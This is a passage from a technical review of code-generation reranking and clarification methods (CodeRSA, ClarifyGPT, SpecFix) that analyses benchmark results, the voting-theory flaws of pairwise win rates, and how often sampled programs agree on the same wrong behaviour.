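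CodeRSA came first in ten of the 12 settings. Consensus-WUCS beat it by 0.2 and 1.3 points in the other two, both with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. CodeRSA beat Coder and CoderReviewer in all 12. Its 7.9-point lead over CoderReviewer on HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-7B is 13 of the 164 tasks, a much larger gain than either 2025 version could show. Even in its best setting, CodeRSA gained less than half of the headroom.

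The size of CodeRSA's lead also depends on which method it is compared with. Its largest lead over CoderReviewer was 13.9 points, on MBPP+ with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. In that setting, CoderReviewer did worse than random choice, and Consensus-WUCS did slightly better than CodeRSA.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods with McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks that only one of two methods gets right are split too unevenly between them to be luck. They ran it separately for every seed. CodeRSA's lead over CoderReviewer was significant in 27 of the 60 runs, and its lead over Consensus-WUCS in 29. The lead over CoderReviewer was significant for all five seeds in only two settings, the two where CoderReviewer did worse than random. In three settings it was not significant for any seed. A consistent direction across 12 settings is better evidence than any one of these tests, so CodeRSA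 is probably the better method for models like these, usually by a few points.

The main table leaves out obvious competitors, such as methods that run the code. It also lacks a version of Coder or CoderReviewer that averages over tokens, as did the first test of CodeRSA. Part of the lead may still come from avoiding short, generic programs, as it did on task 784.

The wording of the prompt that asks for descriptions matters a little. CodeRSA stayed ahead of CoderReviewer and Consensus-WUCS with two alternative prompts in four settings, but one of those prompts reduced its lead over CoderReviewer from 2.7 points to 0.6 on MBPP+ with Qwen2.5-7B.

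CodeRSA seems to help most when the candidates behave differently from one another. Cao and colleagues drew 1,000 pools from all the settings and ranked them by how often two candidates in a pool had different outcomes on the benchmark's tests. They then compared the methods in each quarter:

| Diversity of behaviour | Most accurate method |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | CoderReviewer and Consensus-WUCS |
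| Second quarter | Consensus-WUCS |
| Third quarter | CodeRSA |
| Highest quarter | CodeRSA |

We would expect this from a method based on contrasts, since ten programs that do the same thing offer nothing to contrast. But Cao and colleagues point out that the quarters also differ in their mix of models and benchmarks, so diversity may not be the cause. A diverse pool also does not necessarily mean the instruction is ambiguous, because assorted bugs produce diversity too.

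CodeRSA now takes much less time than was reported for the earlier versions, but it is still much slower than its rivals. On 100 MBPP+ tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, it took 3.16 seconds per task on one A100 processor, not counting the time to write the candidates. CoderReviewer took 0.42 seconds, and Coder and Consensus-WUCS took 0.22 each. Using CoderReviewer to pick the best five candidates first reduced CodeRSA's time to 1.24 seconds. In four settings, this shortcut never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, and it slightly raised accuracy on MBPP+. Larger pools require more computation but may be worth it. In a single run on HumanEval+ with Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 42.1% with two candidates to 53.4% with 20.

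### Neither half of the score works well alone

Cao and colleagues also ran CodeRSA with only the win rate and with only the average support:

| Benchmark | Model | Random choice | Win rate alone | Average support alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 34.3 | 40.1 | 32.9 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 59.9 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 71.2 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
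| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-70B | 47.4 | 54.9 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 36.2 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 74.3 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-70B | 61.1 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-8B | 15.1 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 34.0 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 41.8 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 |
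| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-70B | 36.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.5 |

Combining the win rate with the average support gives the best result in every row. Used alone, the win rate does better than the average support in nine of the 12 settings, and Cao and colleagues describe it as the main contrastive signal, but it does worse than CoderReviewer in seven. The average support alone does worse than random choice in seven settings, yet adding it to the win rate raises accuracy by up to about eight points.

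A likely explanation is that the two halves have opposite biases. The margin is higher for a candidate that fits its opponents' descriptions badly, which favours correct, specific programs but also long or peculiar ones that fit hardly anything. The average support penalises those long or peculiar programs, but used alone it would favour generic ones.

Some algebra, which isn't in the paper, makes this more precise. Suppose CodeRSA used the average margin instead of the win rate and added the two halves without rescaling them. The candidate's fit to its opponents' descriptions would then appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and would almost cancel. What remains, apart from terms that are the same for every candidate, is roughly

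L(i₀, cᵢ) + the average of L(dᵢ, cⱼ) over the other candidates cⱼ

The first term is Coder's score. The second measures how well the description of cᵢ suits the other programs in the pool, which is a kind of agreement. The real method uses wins and standard deviations, so the cancellation is only partial. But it suggests that CodeRSA's accuracy comes from a mixture of probability, agreement and contrast, and only partly from reasoning about what else the user could have said.

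### The test against an unmerged list

To test whether comparing pairs works better than a global comparison, Cao and colleagues built a version of RSA that compares all eleven instructions at once without merging any. Its literal listener divides each program's probability by the total for the ten candidates. Its pragmatic listener multiplies the speaker's probability by a prior, which is Coder's probabilities, also divided by their total.

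| Benchmark | Model | Coder | Unmerged global RSA | Win rate alone | CodeRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 59.9 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 41.6 | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 76.5 |

CodeRSA beat the global version by 2.1 to 9.5 points. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that local comparisons reduce the harm done by paraphrases. They warn, however, that their baseline is only a stand-in for full RSA.

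The evidence for that explanation is weak. The winning margins come from the complete CodeRSA score, which combines the pairwise win rate with average support. The win rate alone lost to the unmerged global version in three of the four settings.

The prior is the other difficulty. The global version's accuracy is within 2.4 points of Coder's in every setting, and the formula shows why. Each program's probability under an instruction is now a share of the pool, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose Coder's first choice has 93% of the pool's probability under i₀. Even if it fits all ten induced instructions perfectly, the speaker's probability for it is at least 0.93/10.93, or 0.085, and multiplying by the prior gives at least 0.079. No other candidate can score above 0.07, so Coder's choice always wins. A log-probability lead of five over every other candidate is enough to cause this. On task 784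 the wrong program led the right one by more than 13, so the global version could not have returned the right program, with or without paraphrases on its list.

A fair test of dilution would run this same formula with merged and unmerged instructions. Cao and colleagues don't run this test or compare pairwise CodeRSA with the clustered version. The published results for the two versions aren't comparable, because they come from different benchmarks and different sets of candidates. It is therefore unknown whether pairwise comparison is more accurate than merging.

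### Repeated rivals still bring repeated votes

In theory, comparing candidates in pairs removes only part of the problem. If three candidates follow the same reading of the instruction, every other candidate is compared with that reading three times, and all three results count towards that candidate's win rate.

CodeRSA's win rate is the same calculation as Copeland's method, an election rule in which each candidate meets every other in a head-to-head contest and scores one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Ramon Llull described a form of it in 1299, and Arthur Copeland proposed it again in 1951. Voting theorists know that the method fails independence of clones, the standard requirement that adding a near-copy of one candidate shouldn't change the chances of the others.

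The earlier example with two rival instructions, q₁ and q₂, shows the failure. Programs A and B both had a probability of 0.30 under the user's instruction. A had 0.10 under q₁ and 0.02 under q₂, while B had 0.02 and 0.14. Using natural logarithms, A's value of U is 1.10 against a q₁ program and 2.71 against a q₂ program, and B's values are 2.71 and 0.76. Suppose the q₁ and q₂ programs each have a U of 2 against both A and B. A then loses to q₁ programs and beats q₂ programs, and B does the reverse. Suppose also that A beats B, and that q₁ programs draw with q₂ programs.

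| | Win rate with one q₁ program | Win rate with three q₁ programs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| B | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Each q₁ program | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The q₂ program | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A wins the first tournament and B wins the second, just as in the unmerged global comparison. B gains because the extra candidates are copies of a program that it beats.

This can't happen to a candidate that beats every opponent, such as the correct program for task 784, because it also beats the copies and its win rate stays at 1. But CodeRSA adds the average support to the win rate, and repetition affects that average too. If seven of the ten induced instructions describe the same behaviour, they have 70% of the weight in the average, so programs that fit the most popular reading get a higher score.

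Cao and colleagues argue that a paraphrase of the user's instruction is a weak competitor, because a program fits both wordings about equally well and the difference is close to zero. They add that the win rate further reduces the harm from paraphrases, since it doesn't depend on the size of the margins. But a margin of 0.01 then counts as a full win, which can favour a reading simply because more candidates follow it.

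Suppose six candidates sort the elements and four keep their order, and every candidate wins exactly half of its matches against the other group. If programs with the same behaviour drew with one another, and a draw counted as half a win, every candidate would finish with 4.5 wins out of nine. In practice, small differences in wording will decide the matches within each group. If those differences put each group in a strict order, the best sorting program wins all five matches within its group and two outside it, seven in total. The best order-keeping program wins three within its group and three outside it, six in total. A program from the larger group therefore wins, although the two groups were even in their matches against each other. Treating very small margins as draws would avoid this, but CodeRSA counts a draw only when the margin is exactly zero.

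The available evidence does support ignoring the size of the margins. In four settings, Cao and colleagues compared the win rate with two scores that use size, the average margin and the sum of the positive margins:

| Score | Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B on MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-7B on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 40.1 | 36.2 | 51.8 | 68.8 |
| Average margin | 38.2 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 67.8 |
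| Sum of positive margins | 37.4 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 67.1 |

The win rate was best in all four, beating the next best by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The differences are small, but they make sense if the size of a margin depends heavily on the length and style of a description. A few huge margins can then outweigh the rest, which may do more harm than counting tiny margins as wins.

This test doesn't measure the effect of repeated rivals, because all three scores count every rival separately. The shortcut with five candidates is slightly more relevant. Removing half of the rivals hardly changed CodeRSA's accuracy, so their exact number may not matter much on these benchmarks. But CoderReviewer selected which candidates to remove, and it didn't check for duplicates.

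Some pairwise election rules pass the clone test, including ranked pairs and the Schulze method. *Split Cycle* (2020) introduces another and places it in a small family of such rules. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the Split Cycle rule ignores the narrowest of the three victories. It therefore depends on the size of the margins, which proved unreliable in CodeRSA.

A simpler remedy would be to group equivalent rivals and average the results against each group, so that three q₁ programs count as one opponent. In the example above, A's win rate would stay at 2/3 however many q₁ programs the pool contained. This would again require the equivalence judgements that the pairwise version dropped. But mistakes might do less harm than before, because wrongly grouping two rivals would reduce the weight of each match without removing either from the comparison.

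## When samples disagree, and when they are all wrong together

When six programs for "remove duplicates from a list" sort the result and four keep the original order, a reranking method still returns one of them. The software could instead ask the user which behaviour is right.

### Asking the user about the difference

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a system on this idea. They assume that a clear instruction leads a model to write programs that behave alike even if their code differs, while an unclear instruction leads to programs that behave differently. ClarifyGPT has five steps:

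1. The model writes some test inputs, and the software produces many more by making small changes to them.
2. The model writes several programs. The software runs them all on the inputs and sorts them into program clusters.
3. If there is only one cluster, the software returns one of its programs without asking anything.
4. If there are several, the software takes one program from each and prompts the model to compare them, work out what is unclear in the instruction, and write questions about it.
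5. The software adds the questions and the user's answers to the instruction, and the model writes the final program.

One MBPP task is to write a function "to sort a list of elements". ClarifyGPT produced one question, whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that generates questions for every request, produced five. One was about which programming language to use, though the prompt already contained a line of Python.

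Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with ten people with at least three years of Python experience. GPT-4's programs disagreed on 140 of the 427 hand-verified MBPP tasks, and the model wrote an average of 2.85 questions about each of these tasks. With the participants' answers, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, or about 42 more tasks, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer.

The participants had no intentions of their own for these programs, so they worked out what each task required from its tests. The same tests graded the final program, so the participants' answers could have passed on details that the tests revealed. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because accuracy also rose from 51.52% to 60.19% on a stricter version of MBPP with about 100 tests per task.

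Noticing a disagreement seems to be easier than writing a good question about it. In a separate experiment, a model simulated the user, and the prompts contained zero to three worked examples. GPT-4's average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75% with three examples, but only to 68.59% with none.

### Rewriting the instruction without asking

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, try to resolve the disagreement without a user. Their tool, SpecFix, samples 20 programs, sorts them into clusters, and computes two measures. The first is semantic entropy, applied here to program clusters instead of wordings. If p(K) is the share of programs in cluster K, then

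SE = −Σ p(K) × log₂ p(K), summed over all clusters K

This is 0 when all the programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more clusters. The second measure is example consistency, the average share of the prompt's worked examples that the programs get right:

EC = Σ p(K) × (share of examples that K passes), summed over all clusters K

The task about swapping cases and replacing vowels shows how SpecFix uses them. The function should swap the case of every letter and then replace each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. The input "test" should give "TGST", because the "e" becomes "E" and then "G". Only two of DeepSeek-V3's 20 programs did this. The other 18 turned "test" into "TgST" and failed both examples in the prompt. So

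SE = −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.469

EC = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

A majority vote would return one of the 18 wrong programs. SpecFix instead selects the largest cluster that passes every example, which here is the cluster of two. It then shows the model the selected and rejected programs with their outputs, and asks it to find the wording that allowed both and change the instruction as little as possible. The new instruction puts the two operations in separate sentences, the second beginning with "Additionally". Given this version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the correct program every time.

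For comparison, Jia and colleagues had the model write questions in the style of ClarifyGPT and answer them itself using the examples. Four of its five questions about this task were irrelevant, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. None of the programs it wrote afterwards passed.

When no cluster passes the examples, SpecFix takes a program from the largest cluster and has the model fix it until it does. It then rewrites the instruction to match the fixed program. This is how it solved the task about repeating connections in a graph, where all 20 programs had failed the same example. (The published algorithm accepts a new instruction only if the entropy falls. It was already zero on this task, so the software presumably applies a looser rule.)

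If the prompt contains no example, SpecFix has to favour the largest cluster. It then writes that cluster's reading into the instruction, which makes the programs agree but provides no evidence that they do what the user wants. In tests, removing example consistency lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for removing semantic entropy.

The results differ between versions of the paper:

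| | June 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 4 |
| Benchmarks | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench |
| Instructions changed | 23.93% | 43.58% |
| Gain in pass@1, as reported | 4.3 points | 4.09 points |
| Gain in pass@1, averaged from the published scores | 3.6 points | 3.7 points |

The share of changed instructions rose mainly because of LiveCodeBench, where SpecFix changed 66% to 82% of instructions, compared with 17% to 40% on the other two benchmarks. The 43.58% figure is not an estimate of how many instructions are ambiguous, because LiveCodeBench problems are hard and programs with different bugs also disagree. According to counts in Jia and colleagues' June version, about a third of the changes improved the model's score on the task, 11% lowered it, and the rest made no difference.

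Many of the flaws seem to lie in the instructions themselves, since instructions rewritten for one model raised other models' scores by an average of 10.48%. But some rewrites suit only the model that wrote them. On MBPP+, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites raised its own pass@1 on those tasks from 44.0% to 52.2% but lowered the other three models' scores by 3 to 6 points.

Jia and colleagues trace most of the harmful changes to cases where two clusters were similar in size and the larger one was wrong. In such cases, SpecFix can let the user choose between two programs. This choice was necessary for 10.8% of the changes, and in a simulation it halved the rate of harmful ones. Choosing between two outputs is easier than answering several questions about wording.

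### Disagreement is not the same as ambiguity

ClarifyGPT treats an instruction as ambiguous if its semantic entropy is above zero. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, define ambiguity differently, as the part of a model's error that better wording would remove:

ambiguity = E(U) − E(U*)

Here E(U) is the model's error rate under the user's wording, U, and E(U*) is its error rate under the best reasonable wording of the same request. The two definitions can give opposite answers. The first two rows below use the results for DeepSeek-V3, and the last is an invented contest problem for which ten programs have ten different bugs:

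| Task | Semantic entropy | Error, original wording | Error, clear wording | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating connections | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped cases and vowels | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Contest problem | 3.32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contest problem would trigger questions that can't help, since the model can't solve it under any wording. One added sentence is enough to correct every program for the repeating connections, but that task would trigger no question. Entropy is still the more practical measure, because anyone can compute it without knowing what the user wants. Its reliability depends on how often a model's programs all agree on the wrong behaviour.

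### A test for collapse

To measure this, Richter and Papadakis say that a model's answers to a task have collapsed if all its programs fall into one cluster. Collapse is benign if the programs' shared behaviour is correct and detrimental if it is wrong. Someone who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell the two cases apart.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, usually with ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. The tasks came from MBPP+, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The experiments also included underspecified versions of each benchmark, with Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory tasks for MBPP+ and Akli and colleagues' altered tasks for the other two.

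The procedure draws one program at a time and runs it on the benchmark's test inputs. It stops as soon as a program behaves differently from the earlier ones, since a single exception disproves collapse. If the first k programs all behave the same, it records a collapse.

No finite number of programs can prove that a model would never do anything else. Suppose that all other behaviours together have a probability of ε per draw. The chance that k draws miss them all is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the test needs

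k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

programs, where the brackets mean rounding up. With δ set to 0.05, for 95% confidence, agreement rules out surprisingly little:

| Programs that agree | Largest total probability of other behaviours not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten agreeing programs are therefore compatible with a second reading that the model would follow a quarter of the time.

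### How often every program is wrong

Underspecified instructions increased disagreement on average. The chance that two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs differed on a random test input was 2.79 times as high as on the original tasks. But on half to three quarters of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs still behaved alike.

These are the rates of detrimental collapse, the share of all tasks on which the programs agreed and were wrong:

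| Benchmark | Original tasks | Underspecified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | About 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times the original rate |
| MBPP+ | 10% to 16% | 23% to 55% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times the original rate |

Not all of these cases are misread instructions. Some of the original MBPP tasks are flawed, such as the one about the maximum of a mixed list. On LiveCodeBench, the programs may share a bad algorithm, which would explain why making the instructions less clear hardly changed the rate.

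The highest rates for MBPP also need caution. GPT-4.1-mini collapsed detrimentally on 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones. The last figure is high partly because the tests still expect the answer to the original task. The rate for ambiguous tasks is a better guide to what happens when a user writes an unclear request, though it could also be too high. If an altered task no longer specifies the inputs, all ten programs might expect the wrong inputs and crash in the same way, which a user would notice immediately.

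In practice nobody has the benchmark's test inputs, so Richter and Papadakis repeated the experiment with 1,000 generated inputs per task. On most of the underspecified benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose by a relative 3% to 14%, because the generated inputs separated fewer of the wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell by about half.

The study has other weaknesses. All the tasks are short, self-contained Python problems, the flaws in the altered versions are artificial, and the three models date from 2025. The results table lists identical pass rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on the incomplete tasks at every sample size, which looks like a copying error. An AI provider might also return stored answers to repeated requests, which would look like agreement between samples. Richter and Papadakis used different sessions and access keys to avoid this,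 and they found collapse in the open-weight model too.

### Why no reranker can help

The published figures for GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous MBPP tasks are detailed enough to divide the tasks into four groups:

| | At least one correct program | No correct program |
|---|---|---|
| All ten programs agree | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| The programs disagree | 18.5% | 31.2% |

When all ten programs agreed, they were wrong 46% of the time, so agreement on these tasks was weak evidence that the model had interpreted the instruction correctly.

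Better selection can improve results only in the group with 18.5% of the tasks. Across all tasks, random choice would be right 36.4% of the time and a perfect chooser about 45.8%, a difference of 9.4 points. No reranker can succeed on the other 54.2% of tasks because they have no correct candidate.

Merging instructions can't solve this problem. If all ten programs sort a list that the user wanted in its original order, CodeRSA will choose a program that sorts the list, no matter how it groups the programs' descriptions. Comparing candidates in pairs fails for the same reason.

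Drawing more programs helps only modestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the ambiguous MBPP tasks was 44.0% with one attempt, and with 25 attempts it wrote at least one correct program for only 52.1% of them.

### What a simulated user could recover

Unlike a reranker, a user can supply information that is missing from both the instruction and the candidates. Richter and Papadakis tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same procedure as ClarifyGPT. A second model, given the intended behaviour, played the user. Whenever its programs disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question and wrote a new set, until they all agreed.

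| Benchmark | Before questions | After questions | Original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, accuracy rose to 46.8% after the first question and 51.3% after about four rounds. The second figure is higher than the 45.8% that a perfect chooser could have reached with the original ten programs, but still 24.5 points below the score on the original tasks. Part of that gap could come from the model having seen the original tasks in training.

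In nearly half of the remaining failures, the first ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour, so the model asked no questions. In the rest, it asked but still chose a wrong program. Richter and Papadakis explain that the questions come from differences between the programs. If two programs share a basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists.

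The rate of detrimental collapse on these tasks rose from 23.0% at the start to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. The conversation continues until the programs agree, so any task that ends in failure also ends in collapse. The rise is therefore not evidence that the questions caused the errors.

### Catching a mistake that every program shares

One response to collapse is to draw more programs. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, detrimental collapse fell from 19.6% with five programs to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. The cost grows in proportion. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 378 tasks costs about $13 with ten programs each and $33 with 25. About 300 programs per task could rule out other behaviours down to a probability of 1%, but would cost over $391. That is about a dollar per task, which might be reasonable for an important function but not for every function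 in a large project.

Generating more programs also tends to reveal disagreement without producing a correct program. When Qwen3-32B generated 25 programs instead of ten for each ambiguous task, the share of tasks on which all the programs agreed fell from 73.0% to 23.8%, while the share with at least one correct program rose only from 51.2% to 54.8%. The extra programs are therefore much more useful for deciding when to ask the user for clarification than for finding better candidates.

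Raising the temperature requires no extra computation, but its effect is small. For GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP, detrimental collapse fell from 15.1% at a temperature of 0.2 to 11.1% at 0.6 and 10.3% at 1.0. Richter and Papadakis warn that temperatures near or above 1 often make the programs worse.

A worked example can expose a shared mistake without more sampling. Richter and Papadakis include SpecFix among the methods that depend on disagreement, which is only partly fair because SpecFix also checks the programs against any examples in the prompt. Nearly every task in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ includes an example, but someone who types "remove duplicates from a list" usually doesn't provide one, so asking for the correct output on `[3, 1, 3, 2]` may be the most useful question.

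The software could also ask questions without waiting for the programs to disagree. İnan and colleagues tried this on 155 plotting tasks, with GPT-4o playing both the programmer and a user who could see the reference code. When the prompt told the programmer to cooperate and consider what the user had in mind, pass@1 rose from 68.38% to 79.44%. It rose less, to 75.23%, when the user could see only the finished plot. When the programmer instead tried to find and answer an unstated question behind each request, pass@1 fell to 66.34%.

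Asking clarifying questions about every request wastes the time of users whose instructions were already clear. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) instead trained a small classifier to label requests as clear or unclear from the text alone. It takes less than a tenth of a second and needs no sample programs, so a collapse can't affect it. But it was right only 73% of the time and missed 29% of the unclear requests, and its training and test data were all synthetic. The model that writes the questions took an average of 133 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware.

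In Darji and Lutellier's study, ten students judged the final answers after clarification more correct than the baseline's in 66% of 50 conversations. The comparison favours their system because the baseline had to answer a vague request with no further information. A model wrote the users' replies, so the students were judging whether an answer suited someone else's request.

*ClarifyCoder* (2025) describes a more direct approach that trains the code model itself to recognise unclear instructions and ask about them before writing code. Richter and Papadakis note that its synthetic training examples come from ClarifyGPT's strategy. If that strategy selected only instructions for which programs disagreed, the training data would include few instructions for which every program reflected the same misreading.
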